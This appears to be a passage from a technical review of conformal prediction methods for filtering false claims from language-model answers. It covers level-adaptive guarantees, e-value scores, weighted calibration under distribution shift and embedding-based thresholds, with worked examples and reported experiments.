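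A comparison by gender exists for prediction sets but not for free text. In their study using language models as stand-ins for human decision-makers, Liu and colleagues measured coverage on BiosBias, a collection of biographies. With a single threshold and a 90% target, coverage was 90.9% for women and 88.2% for men. Separate thresholds for women and men brought both to within about 0.1 percentage points of the target, but the average set for men grew from 1.70 labels to 2.03, and the share of men whose set contained a single label fell from 60% to 29%.

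The largest gap in the evidence concerns language. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models invent more in languages with little training text, and that larger models reduce the problem without removing it, but it measured error rates with no filter applied. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) does apply a threshold, but to structured decisions, and its "coverage" is the share of requests that a system handles without deferring to a human. With one threshold for all languages, the system defers more often in some of them, so their speakers get less automation and may wait longer. The paper warns against lowering the threshold for those languages without measuring the errors that would then get through. Nobody seems to have published how often false claims in free text survive filtering in each language.

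## Error levels that change with the prompt (2024–2026)

The biography experiments used a different threshold for each person but the same target for everyone. With a fixed 90% target, a filter has to delete most of the text on subjects the model handles badly. Cherian and colleagues give the example of a question about the shingles vaccine. To guarantee with 90% probability that the answer contains no false claim, the filter has to remove nearly all of it, whereas at 63% it can keep nearly everything. Many readers would prefer the longer answer, provided that the 63% is accurate.

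Level-adaptive conformal prediction replaces the fixed error level α with a function α(X) of the prompt and shows the user the stated probability 1−α(X) beside each answer. It lets coverage fall on hard topics and is meant to report the lower coverage accurately, whereas group-by-group methods are meant to keep coverage at one target across all topics.

### Learning the level and calibrating to it

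The operator first decides what makes an answer useful, such as keeping at least 70% of its claims. The operator then uses labelled data kept apart from the calibration set to find the smallest error level at which each answer would have met that criterion. A function fitted to these levels predicts the level for a new prompt from its features. If the function predicts badly, some answers will lose more claims than intended and others will have a higher error level than necessary, but the guarantee still holds because the calibration comes afterwards.

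Calibration uses the augmented quantile regression of Gibbs and colleagues, but each prompt's pinball loss has its own error level α(X) instead of a common α. At an error level of 0.37, as in the shingles example, a threshold that is too low has 1.7 times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. At 0.1, it has nine times the loss. The regression therefore sets higher thresholds for prompts with stronger guarantees.

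The argument about nudging a coefficient still works, because α(X) is fixed before calibration and the fit treats all n+1 prompts alike. With randomisation the result is

E[f(X)(1_A − (1−α(X)))] = 0 for every f in the function class F,

where 1_A again indicates an acceptable output. Suppose F contains a function that equals 1 for cardiology questions with a stated probability between 60% and 70%, and 0 for all other prompts. If the stated probabilities in that group average 66%, then the chance that a filtered answer in the group is free of false claims is also 66%. The same agreement holds for every topic and every band of stated probabilities that has its own function in the class.

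### Why the level must be in the function class

Leaving α(X) out of the class can make the stated probability meaningless. For example, two equally common kinds of question might both have calibration scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. On the second kind, the model's true claims have lower confidence scores, so a high threshold would delete too many of them. The level function therefore sets the stated probability at 90% for the first kind and 60% for the second. Thresholds of 0.90 and 0.60 would achieve these probabilities.

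If F contains only constants, there is just one threshold. The guarantee then requires only that average coverage equal the average stated probability, which is 75%. A threshold of 0.75 achieves this by giving 75% coverage on both kinds of question. The guarantee holds exactly, but the user who sees "90%" gets less coverage than stated, and the user who sees "60%" loses claims unnecessarily. In Cherian and colleagues' experiment on synthetic data, calibrating with a constant class left the stated probability with no useful relation to the actual one.

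Adding α(X) to the class fixes the problem in the example. The coverage errors on the two kinds of question, e₁ and e₂, must now satisfy both e₁ + e₂ = 0 and 0.1e₁ + 0.4e₂ = 0, so both are zero. With three or more levels, these two conditions no longer force every error to be zero. Coverage could be higher than promised at middle levels and lower than promised at the extremes, as in the earlier example with difficulty. An operator who wants "60%" and "80%" each to be right can add an indicator for each band of levels, but this requires fitting more coefficients.

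### The medical question experiment

Cherian and colleagues tested the method on medical questions from four sources: common health searches (HealthSearchQA), patients' questions to an online health service (K-QA), enquiries to the US National Library of Medicine (LiveQA), and questions about drugs (MedicationQA). They split the questions at random 100 times, each time using 2,354 for calibration and 500 for testing. They designed the level function to keep at least 70% of the claims in an answer.

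Under that requirement, the stated probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85%. This means that about half of filtered answers contain a false claim at the lower end and about one in seven at the upper end, a difference that a uniform figure would hide. Even the highest probability was below 90%, so a 90% guarantee was not compatible with keeping most of the text.

These percentages depend on labels that treat the reference answer supplied with each question as the truth, and some of those references came from language models. Like the Wikipedia checks on biographies, the labels can mark true statements false and false ones true, and the stated probability is calibrated to the labels, including their mistakes. The sources also differ greatly in size. LiveQA has only about a hundred questions, so a success rate near 70% measured on all of them has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points.

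### Retraining the confidence score

Some of the weakness in these guarantees comes from the confidence scores. When false claims often score higher than true ones, a threshold that removes the false claims also removes many true ones. Conditional boosting, the other new method in the paper, retrains the score to keep as many claims as possible after calibration.

The retrained score is a weighted combination of simpler ones, such as a claim's agreement with repeated answers and the model's own estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. Training adjusts the weights, which is difficult because new weights change the thresholds as well as the claims' scores. The training algorithm must therefore account for how each threshold changes with the weights.

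With a constant function class, the threshold equals one of the calibration scores, and that calibration score comes from one particular false claim. A sufficiently small change in the weights leaves the order of the scores as it was, so the threshold moves exactly as much as that claim's score does. With d features, the fitted thresholds generally pass exactly through d of the calibration scores. Write φ(x) for the features of a new prompt, Φ for the square table of features of those d calibration prompts, and s for their scores. The threshold is then

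τ(x) = φ(x)ᵀ Φ⁻¹ s,

a weighted sum of d scores. As long as a small change in the weights leaves the same d prompts on the fitted surface, the derivative of the threshold is the same weighted sum of the derivatives of their scores. For instance, if the fit has a constant and one feature, and passes through prompts at feature values 2 and 4, the threshold at 3 is the average of their two scores. Raising the first score by 0.02 raises that threshold by 0.01.

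The number of claims kept is also hard to optimize, because it jumps whenever a score crosses a threshold and is flat in between. Replacing the jump with a smooth curve gives a quantity that gradient methods can improve. At each step, one part of the training data is used to set the thresholds and another to measure how many claims are kept. Training does not use the calibration set, so the final guarantee applies to the learned score as it would to any other fixed score.

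At a fixed 90% target, boosting raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%, a large gain, but the filter still deletes about three claims in five on average. An operator can use both better scores and weaker guarantees, since they address different parts of the problem.

### Biographies with varying promises

Cherian and colleagues also let the level vary in their biography experiment, again allowing up to three false claims. When they tried requiring zero errors while keeping a useful amount of text, the stated probability rarely rose above 50%.

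The length of a biography explains much of this. Suppose it has 27 claims, the average in the sample described earlier, and that each is independently true with the same probability. That probability must be 97.5% for an even chance of no errors, but only about 87% for an even chance of at most three. Real errors cluster, so these figures are only a guide, but they show how most claims can be true while guarantees about whole biographies remain very weak. Deleting the least confident claims helps only if the confidence scores identify the false ones, and only as much as they do.

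Allowing three errors raises the stated probability without making the text more accurate. Such a biography marked "80%" may contain three false claims even when the guarantee holds, and nothing in it shows which claims are false.

### Choosing a level after seeing the answer

Level-adaptive prediction requires the operator to fix the rule α(X) before calibration, but many users would prefer to see the output first. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) describes a physician who receives seven possible diagnoses at 99% coverage and would gladly accept 98% if that cut the list to three. Users may also want to claim a stricter level after seeing the output. In an example from *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues, 2025), the first two steps of a mathematical solution survive filtering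 at an error level of 10% and would also have survived at 1%, so the user naturally wants to quote 1%.

Choosing the error level after seeing the filter's output breaks the ordinary guarantee. Suppose every answer from a model consists of one false claim, and the filter has nine calibration answers. The claim's confidence is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so at a preset level of 30% the filter lets it through in three cases out of ten, as guaranteed. If the user instead sees that a claim has survived and then quotes the strictest level at which it would have done so, that level is 10%, 20% or 30%, each in one case out of ten. False claims still get through in three cases out of ten, but in two of those the user now quotes a level stricter than 30%.

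One way to measure the damage is to divide each failure by the level quoted for it, so that a failure at 10% counts as 10 and one at 30% as 3.3. At the preset 30%, the expected value is 0.3/0.3 = 1. With the revised levels it is

(1/10)(1/0.1 + 1/0.2 + 1/0.3) = 1.83.

If the user may quote any level, including very weak ones, the worst case is 2.93. It rises to 7.5 with 1,000 calibration answers, because the user can choose more extreme levels when the calibration set is larger.

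A different remedy lets an operator study the calibration data before choosing one error level for all future prompts. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) describes a method by Sarkar and Kuchibhotla whose coverage bounds hold for every level at once, with high probability over independent calibration draws. But each bound still applies only to average coverage over new prompts, so it gives no guarantee when the operator picks a new level for each answer based on which claims survive.

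### The e-value repair

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, bring this situation within conformal prediction by requiring

E[1{failure} / α̃] ≤ 1,

where α̃ is the level the user ends up choosing, by whatever means. When α̃ is constant, this reduces to the usual guarantee. The construction uses e-values, which are non-negative random quantities with an expected value of at most one. A theorem by Koning, which they cite, shows that no other kind of quantity gives the same freedom: a score is safe to compare with any level chosen afterwards exactly when its reciprocal is an e-value.

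Ranks aren't enough for this, so the method uses the sizes of the scores. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores, each being the confidence score of the most confident false claim in an answer, or zero if there is none. In the formula that Dhillon and colleagues use for language-model outputs, a new claim with confidence score s has the e-score

(s + S₁ + … + Sₙ) / ((n+1)s),

and the filter keeps it if the e-score is no higher than the chosen level. (They score partial answers in general; this is the version for keeping a single claim.)

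The proof uses the most confident false claim in the new answer. The reciprocal of its e-score is the claim's score divided by the average of all n+1 scores. These ratios average to one across the n+1 answers, and by exchangeability the new answer's ratio is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected value is one. If the false claim passes at level α̃, its e-score is at most α̃, so the penalty for the failure, 1/α̃, is at most the reciprocal. The expected penalty is therefore at most one, however the user chose the level.

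In exchange for this freedom, the user must accept a higher error level to keep the same claim. Suppose a new claim scores 0.95, and the nine calibration scores are those from the first filtering example, which run from 0.00 to 0.94. The rank-based method keeps the claim at an error level of 10%. Its e-score is 0.54, so with e-values the user can keep it only by accepting a 54% error level. This is partly because confidence scores between 0 and 1 are too close together for 0.95 to stand out from the average. Converting them to odds, s/(1−s), spreads out the top of the scale and lowers the e-score to 0.23. Dhillon and colleagues average the e-values from the raw score, the odds and a third conversion, which gives 0.30 here. Any conversion is valid if the operator chooses it in advance. With so few answers, none of these comes near 10%.

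### What the tests found

Dhillon and colleagues provide the direct evidence on language models. Their first test used ProcessBench, a set of solutions to mathematics problems by 12 open models, in which human experts marked the earliest wrong step. Each output consisted of the first steps of a solution and counted as correct only if it stopped before the first error. Two models trained to judge mathematical reasoning provided the confidence scores. The second test used UltraFeedback, a collection of answers from 17 models, with ratings by GPT-4. In one version, an answer counted as correct if it scored highly enough for helpfulness and following instructions; in another, it had to score highly enough for honesty and truthfulness.

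The experiment used 100 random splits, each with half the data for calibration and half for testing. Simulated users chose their error levels after seeing the scores. With e-scores, the average ratio of failures to chosen levels stayed at or below one. With rank-based scores, the ratio exceeded one except when the user rejected every output. The average failure rate for rank-based scores was also higher than the average chosen level.

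The two methods ranked outputs equally well, since their curves of accuracy against the share of correct outputs kept were the same. But when users capped the error level, e-scores stopped earlier on the curve and kept fewer correct outputs. The better of the two judging models improved the trade-off for both methods. The tests show that the guarantee holds on average when users choose the error level, but they don't check topics or levels of difficulty separately, so how well it holds on rare subjects is unknown.

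In the image experiments in *Adaptive Coverage Policies*, Gauthier and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose the error level for each image, using 100 calibration images from ten classes. The network learned by treating each calibration image in turn as if it were new. At one setting, the prediction sets averaged 1.63 labels, compared with 1.92 for e-values with a fixed level and 1.18 for ordinary conformal prediction at that same level. Adapting the level therefore removed less than half of the increase in set size that came from using e-values. Gauthier and colleagues concede that an operator with a history of earlier predictions may do better to learn the level from that history and then use ordinary conformal prediction. This is close to what Cherian and colleagues do with their separate training data.

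*Backward Conformal Prediction* lets the user limit the size of the prediction set, for example to three diagnoses, and finds the smallest error level at which the e-value set meets that limit. It then estimates the average error level from the calibration data, so that the user can reject the sets if the estimated coverage is too low. On a breast cancer dataset with two possible diagnoses, ordinary conformal prediction at a 2% error level gave one of 200 patients an empty set and 33 an uninformative set containing both diagnoses, which the backward method never returns.

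Gauthier and colleagues point out a simpler method for sets of a fixed size, such as always returning the top three labels and counting how often the calibration answers are among them. The same method works for a claim filter. An operator who always keeps the most confident 70% of claims can count the calibration answers in which those claims are all true. E-values become useful when the size rule depends on the calibration data, or when the user wants a separate error level for each output.

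### What an after-the-fact promise allows

The ratio guarantee can hold even when coverage at a particular quoted level is far below that level. If users quote 90% on a tenth of all prompts and every one of those answers fails, those failures contribute 0.1 × 1/0.1 = 1 to the expected ratio, which is allowed if nothing fails elsewhere. The inequality alone therefore sets no minimum coverage for the answers labelled "90%", just as marginal coverage sets none for a topic with a tenth of the prompts. Level-adaptive calibration rules this out for any band of levels that the operator includes in the function class.

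The average of the quoted levels also doesn't necessarily bound the overall failure rate. Gauthier and colleagues derive that bound through an approximation that is accurate when the level varies little. If half the prompts have a level of 1% and half have a level of 50%, the average is 25.5%, but the inequality would allow every answer in the second half to fail, for an overall failure rate of 50%. In the image and breast cancer tests of the backward method, measured coverage was always higher than the average level implied. This is reassuring for those datasets, where the scores were conservative, but caution is still needed when levels vary as widely as a general-purpose chatbot's would.

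### Is a calibrated 60% any use?

A hospital may require that no more than one answer in ten contain a false claim. For that hospital, an accurate 60% only confirms that the answer breaks the rule. The objection is correct but incomplete, and it applies to most of the medical answers above.

The argument is less persuasive when someone can check the answer. If checking catches every error, it is worthwhile whenever the harm from an undetected error, multiplied by its probability, exceeds the burden of checking. The harm must therefore be more than 2.7 times the burden at a stated level of 63%, and more than ten times at 90%. A librarian answering a casual enquiry and a pharmacist confirming a dose would make different decisions at the same stated level. If a filter had deleted nearly the whole answer to reach 90%, neither would have much left to check.

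Both approaches can also work with a fixed limit. With e-scores, the user can set a maximum level in advance, such as 10%, and quote a lower one only when the scores support it, a strategy Dhillon and colleagues include in their tests. Because no quoted level exceeds the maximum, the expected-ratio guarantee implies that the overall failure rate doesn't either. With level-adaptive calibration, an operator can show only answers whose stated probability is at least 90% and send the rest to a person. The function class must include an indicator for the shown group, because otherwise those answers could fail more often than the limit allows while the withheld ones offset them in the average.

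In the medical experiment, this rule would have sent almost every question to a person, because the stated probabilities reached only about 85% when 70% of the claims were kept. To release more answers at 90%, the operator would have to accept shorter answers or find a confidence score that better separates true claims from false ones.

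## Deployment prompts that differ from the calibration prompts (2019–2026)

An operator may calibrate a filter on one mix of prompts and then use it on another. The filter in the earlier invented example covers 95% of common prompts and 45% of rare ones. Its average coverage is 90% when a tenth of the prompts are rare, but falls to 70% when half are, even with the same model and threshold.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* how to restore average coverage when the mix of prompts changes but the chance of an error on any given prompt stays the same. Unlike the regression of Gibbs and colleagues, their method corrects for one particular change, which the operator must know or estimate.

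### Weighted conformal prediction

Each calibration prompt gets a weight, which is how much more common that kind of prompt is in use than in calibration:

w(x) = (probability of x in use) / (probability of x in calibration).

Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration prompts are general and 100 are medical, but users send equal numbers of each. Each general prompt has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each medical prompt has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, so each group has a total weight of 500.

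The operator sorts the calibration scores from smallest to largest, as before, but adds up weights instead of counting positions. The setting is the first score at which the running total reaches

(1−α) × (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the new prompt. Its weight raises the required total but never adds to the running total, because its score is unknown and might be the highest of all. At a 90% target, the running total must reach 904.5 for a new medical prompt and 900.5 for a general one. With equal weights, the rule gives the ordinary position k.

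The proof changes one step of the rank argument. Suppose all n+1 prompts and their scores are known, but not which prompt is the new one. Under exchangeability, each prompt has probability 1/(n+1) of being the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability for prompt i is its weight divided by the sum of all n+1 weights, so in the example any medical prompt is nine times as likely as any general one to be the new one. The new score is therefore no higher than the weighted setting with probability at least 1−α.

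If the weights are known, this guarantees P(A) ≥ 1−α for the users' mix of prompts, whatever the model or confidence score. The weights need to be correct only up to a common factor. But overcoverage has no general limit, because one heavily weighted prompt can push the running total far past the target.

With weighting, the guarantee is still an average, but over the new mix of topics. In the example, the higher threshold might cover 99% of general prompts and 81% of medical ones, which averages 90%. By the earlier formula 1−α/p, medical coverage is at least 80%, whereas before the shift it had no guaranteed minimum. Weighting therefore helps topics that have become common but does little for those that are still rare. Separate thresholds for each topic remain valid when the mix of topics changes, so they need no weights.

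Restoring average coverage after a shift does not necessarily restore it for every class. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, calibrated three image classifiers on photographs and tested them on sketches of 1,000 object classes, with a 90% target. Average coverage was about 86%, but 10% to 12% of the classes had coverage below 70%, which would almost never happen by chance with 50 sketches per class. The worst class had zero coverage. A method that uses unlabelled sketches to realign the scores raised average coverage to 89% or 90% but left the worst class at zero.

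### A smaller effective sample

Weighting also makes the threshold less precise, because half the total weight in the example rests on 100 prompts. The effective sample size is a rule of thumb for how many equally weighted examples would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ w(Xᵢ))² / Σ w(Xᵢ)².

In the example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²), or about 360. The standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets therefore rises from 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points, by the formula for that spread. If only ten of the 1,000 calibration prompts were medical, each would have a weight of 50, the effective sample size would be about 40, and the standard deviation would be almost five points.

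Tibshirani and colleagues tested the rule on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise. They shifted the test data by resampling it, and repeated the experiment over 5,000 random splits with a 90% coverage target. Without weights, coverage was 90.2% before the shift and 82.2% after it. With the true weights, coverage after the shift was 90.8%, and it varied between splits about as much as it did for an unweighted method with only n_eff calibration examples.

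The rule can underestimate the standard deviation when the heavily weighted prompts are also the ones that fail most. If coverage in the example is 99% on general prompts and 81% on medical ones, the standard deviation is about two points instead of 1.6.

An operator who wants assurance about the calibration set in use, not just the average over possible sets, has to aim for a stricter level. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives how much stricter. In one example, a rare group is about 21 times as common in deployment as in calibration, and everything else is about 0.99 times as common. A bound based on the largest weight treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller, although the effective sample size is over three-quarters of the original. Worst-case bounds can therefore require far more data than necessary when the shift is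 confined to one small group.

### Estimating the weights

Operators seldom know the weights, but they usually have plenty of unlabelled prompts from users. The standard approach is to train a classifier to tell those prompts from the calibration prompts. If p(x) is its estimate of the probability that x came from a user, and the two samples are the same size, the weight is

w(x) = p(x) / (1 − p(x)).

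A probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4. Small errors in the probability change the weight most when the probability is near 1, where 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and 0.999 gives 999.

In the aerofoil experiment, weights estimated with either of two kinds of classifier gave 91.0% coverage. The conditions were favourable, with only five features and a shift that had exactly the form one of the classifiers assumes. Even so, the other classifier sometimes assigned a probability of 1 to a measurement coming from the shifted data, which implies an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

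With estimated weights, the method targets coverage on the prompt mix those weights describe, which may differ from the mix users send. If the operator weights for an even split between two topics, and coverage is 81% on medical prompts and 99% on the other topic, the expected average is 90%. If 70% of prompts are actually medical, the average is about 86%.

Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, separate the coverage error into two parts. One grows with the mismatch between the weighted calibration inputs and the new ones, and the other shrinks as 1/√n_eff, where n_eff is the effective sample size. Their method chooses weights that reduce the mismatch while keeping any single weight below a limit. On predictions of molecular properties, it cut the coverage error by more than half compared with existing methods. However, their bound is too loose to state as a guarantee, because with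 n_eff = 360 and 95% confidence, the second part alone allows an error of 33 percentage points.

Text makes the estimation much harder because prompts differ in so many ways. If 384 independent features had each shifted enough that correcting for one alone would reduce the effective sample size by 1%, correcting for all of them would reduce 1,000 examples to an effective 1,000 × 0.99³⁸⁴, or about 21. Real features overlap, so the loss would be smaller, but adding features can still make the effective sample size very small, even when the classifier is perfect.

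Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a way around this when the shift comes from a few known variables. If the share of medical prompts has changed but medical prompts themselves look the same as before, the weights depend only on topic, and the operator can calculate them by counting the prompts on each topic. The assumption that medical prompts look the same may well be wrong, because doctors and patients ask different medical questions and the mix of the two can change.

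### Weights from prompt embeddings

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, adapted weighting to prompts and revised the method in May 2026. It relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that place prompts with similar meanings close together. (Other methods use embeddings to set a separate threshold for each prompt.) The steps are:

1. Convert the calibration prompts, and unlabelled prompts from the new domain, into embeddings of 384 numbers.
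2. Train a classifier to tell the two domains apart, and turn its probabilities into weights ŵᵢ for the calibration prompts.
3. Replace the new prompt's own weight with a constant λ. In the revised version, λ is the largest calibration weight.
4. Find the weighted setting as before and apply it to every prompt from the new domain.

The third step keeps the output useful. If the calibration weights add up to 50 and the new prompt has a weight of 10, the new prompt accounts for 10/60, or 17%, of the total. That is more than the 10% allowed at a 90% target, so the running total never gets high enough and the prediction set has to include every answer. If the largest calibration weight is 2, λ accounts for only 2/52, or 4%. Lin and colleagues prove that λ's share is always between 1/(n_eff+1) and 1/(√n_eff+1), where n_eff is the effective sample size. At a 90% target, the method therefore has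 to return every answer when n_eff is below 9, and it always has a usable threshold when n_eff is at least 81.

λ doesn't depend on the new prompt, so every prompt in the domain gets the same threshold. The method adapts to a new subject but not to the difficulty of individual questions within that subject.

It also gives up the exact guarantee, which depended on the new prompt's own weight. In its place, Lin and colleagues prove lower bounds on coverage. The easier one to interpret is

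coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ E[πᵢ TV(Pᵢ, P_new)], where πᵢ = ŵᵢ / (ŵ₁ + … + ŵₙ + λ).

Here Pᵢ is the distribution of calibration scores for prompts with the same embedding as prompt i, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If the weighted average distance is 0.05, the guarantee falls from 90% to 80%. Calculating these distances requires labels from the new domain. Even when nothing has shifted, the lower bound can fall below zero. This happens if half the prompts are easy, half are hard, and their scores never overlap, because the average distance is then 0.5. Another version of the bound returns to 90% when there is no shift, but its error term is just as hard to measure.

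Both bounds require λ to be at least as large as every calibration weight. The first version of the paper set λ to 1 by default, which violates this condition if any weight exceeds 1, but the revision fixes this problem.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 16 open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They used 10,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, covering 17 subjects with six options per question. For each of the 272 ordered pairs of subjects, they calibrated on one subject and tested on the other, with a 90% coverage target. Without weights, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half the pairs fell short. With weights, median coverage rose for all 16 models and far fewer pairs had very low coverage. The prediction sets grew, though Lin and colleagues call the increase modest. Results were similar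 with three embedding models and three classifiers.

Coverage improved most for the pairs where it had been lowest, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that the method corrects for the shift rather than just enlarging every set. But a uniformly stricter threshold could produce the same pattern, since a pair that already has 98% coverage has only two points left to gain. In their tests, coverage also tended to rise with a larger λ, which enlarges the sets whatever the weights are. They didn't compare the method with unweighted sets of the same average size, which would show how much the weights contribute.

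The result may not hold for free text, because a set of sampled answers may not contain a correct one, whereas a set drawn from six options can always include the right answer. A claim filter could use the same weights, because it also has one calibration score per prompt, but Lin and colleagues leave open-ended generation to future work. They mention an earlier text-generation method by Ulmer and colleagues that gives similar examples more weight, with the weights chosen by a rule of thumb.

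Nobody seems to have published a test of prompt weights on filtered free-text answers. The closest is a question-answering test in *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026). Its procedure is designed to certify a threshold at which a system answers at least a stated share of questions and keeps its error rate on those answers below a limit. The test took its labels from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and used NewsQA, which covers news articles, as the new domain. The procedure certified no threshold, and a later check suggested that none would have met both requirements.

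In their 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure issued a certificate in 583 with the true weights but in only eight with estimated weights. Every certificate it issued held. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction, which doesn't guarantee both requirements at once, clearly failed to meet them jointly in 40 settings. They also prove that if an operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can reliably certify both requirements for every possible shift, however much data is available.

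### Prompts unlike anything in the calibration set

Weights can only change how much each existing calibration prompt counts. If the calibration population contains no questions about tax law, a tax-law question has infinite weight. The original method then deletes the whole answer, which avoids false statements but gives the user no information.

Replacing the new prompt's weight with λ can hide the problem. Suppose there are 500 calibration prompts and the classifier gives each a weight of 0.01 because none of them resembles the new domain. With λ = 1, as in the first version, λ is one-sixth of the total weight and the prediction set includes every answer. With λ equal to the largest calibration weight, all the weights are the same and the method returns the ordinary unweighted threshold. The change that satisfied the theorem therefore also stops the method from including every answer when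 the calibration set is least relevant. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem either, since it is 500 when all 500 weights are equal.

This case is close to the MMLU test, where the calibration and test subjects differ by design. Weighting law questions for use on physics can only favour the law questions whose embeddings are most similar to those of physics questions, and the model's errors on those may be poor predictors of its errors on physics.

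An operator can instead offer no guarantee for unfamiliar prompts. A second version of the method by Laghuvarapu and colleagues sets aside the new inputs that the calibration data can't match and calculates weights for the rest. The guarantee covers only those weighted inputs, so a person would have to handle the excluded prompts or the system would have to answer them without a guarantee.

### Changes that prompt weights cannot detect

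A model update can change the chance of an error on every prompt while users keep asking the same questions. The correct prompt weights then all equal 1, so weighting has no effect.

The filters that Chen and colleagues calibrated on GPT-4's claims failed in this way on free text. With answers from Qwen3-4B, the shortfall was largest on mathematics. Some filters that used confidence scores from small models, which check a claim against a reference text, met the target in that test, but only by deleting many true claims, and they did not meet it consistently when other models wrote the answers.

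In another experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the same prompts but replaced between 10% and 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The share of fully factual outputs dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers as well returned that share to the target, but left many more answers empty. To use this fix, an operator would also have to know roughly how many such claims to expect.

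Even the same model can need a new threshold when its inference settings change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models under 12 combinations of two settings that operators often adjust, keeping the questions and the trained models fixed. The settings were the numerical precision of the model's weights, which operators reduce to save memory, and the temperature, which controls how sharply the model's probabilities favour its top choice.

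On MMLU-Pro, with a 90% target, coverage averaged 90.2% when the calibration settings matched those in use. For one combination of settings with low precision and low temperature, coverage averaged 63.9% across thresholds calibrated under the other 11 combinations, and 50.8% with the worst of them. On an easier set of common-sense questions, the same three figures were 91.2%, 82.7% and 78.9%. The covariate-shift assumption therefore requires both a stable rate of wrong answers and confidence scores that behave, on a given prompt, as they did during calibration.

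Pooling calibration data from all 12 combinations gave only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro. Calibrating each combination separately and using the strictest threshold restored the target coverage in nearly every case, but made the prediction sets larger. This works only for combinations the operator has tested. All four benchmarks have fixed lists of answers, so the size of the effect on free text is unknown.

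### Labels from the new setting

Unlabelled prompts can show that the mix of prompts has changed, but not whether the model's errors have changed with it. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a version of this for classification: if the shift is unrestricted, old labels and unlimited new inputs can't determine the right threshold for each class. As in the botanist example, the argument compares two worlds that share all of this data but differ in the labels of the new inputs. The theorem doesn't cover covariate shift, but only because covariate shift rules out one of the two worlds by assumption.

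Their experiments on images and recordings of human movement show that coverage on new kinds of data is unpredictable. With a single threshold calibrated on clip art and tested on photographs, average coverage was 98%, but coverage for the worst class was 19%. Separate thresholds for each class raised the worst class to 86%. In a larger test from sketches to photographs, separate thresholds raised the worst class from 46% to 62% but lowered average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes from 87% to 78%. The old thresholds alone were not enough to predict which result would occur. In a test on movements by new people, weighted conformal prediction raised coverage for many classes but left some well short of the target.

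Han and colleagues propose labeling examples from the new setting as a remedy. For 60 classes and a 90% target, an operator who wants to be 95% sure that every class meets the target needs at least 74 new labels per class, or 4,440 in all, to get a usable threshold for every class. At that minimum, each threshold is the worst score in its class. With 79 labels per class, the prediction sets were still more than four times as large as those from ordinary separate calibration on the same labels, and with 149 they were a little over twice as large.

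## Thresholds learned from prompt embeddings (2026)

Lin and colleagues use embeddings to reweight the calibration set, but they still apply the same threshold to every prompt from the new domain. Embeddings can also be used to give each prompt its own threshold, without sorting prompts into topics. In April 2026, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn, Nakov and Panov applied this idea to claim filters in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*. They trained a small neural network to predict how strict the filter must be for each prompt, then corrected all its predictions by one common factor.

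### From an embedding to a threshold

The method scores confidence from 0 to 1 and uses V, the gap between full confidence and the score of the most confident false claim in an answer. If that claim scores 0.76, V is 0.24, and a filter that keeps only claims scoring above 0.76 removes every false claim. If the answer has no false claims, V is 1. V is small for prompts on which the model is confidently wrong.

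At a target of 80%, a prompt's ideal threshold depends on the 20th percentile of V, the level that V exceeds in 80% of answers to such prompts. The network estimates this percentile:

1. Convert each prompt into an embedding of 768 numbers. Reduce it to 32 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most.
2. Divide the labelled prompts into two parts. On the first, train a two-layer network with the pinball loss to predict the percentile from the 32 numbers. Call its prediction τ(x).
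3. For each prompt in the second part, compute the ratio V/τ(x).
4. Sort these n ratios from largest to smallest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Call it q.
5. For a new prompt x, keep the claims with a confidence score of at least 1 − qτ(x).

Suppose the network predicts 0.30 for a question about a film and 0.10 for one about a landmark. With q = 0.9, the thresholds are 0.73 and 0.91. A false claim scored 0.76 in the film answer and one scored 0.92 in the landmark answer both give a ratio of 0.8, so calibration treats them as equally severe errors. Under a single threshold, the false claim about the landmark would count as much worse.

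### Why the average guarantee survives a bad network

The network learns only from the first part of the data, so once training ends, V/τ(x) is a fixed score for an answer, like any other calibration score. The rank argument therefore applies to the ratios. The new prompt's ratio is among the k largest with probability at least 1−α, and whenever it is, the filter keeps no false claim.

This argument does not require the predictions to be accurate. A network that always returns the same number gives the ordinary single threshold. One that returns random positive numbers still reaches 80% on average, although it will usually delete more than necessary. The predictions must be positive, because dividing by a negative number would reverse the order of the scores.

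The first version of the paper proves the result only for the exact percentile, which is unknown in practice, and reverses the inequality in its acceptance condition. The revised proof covers any fitted network.

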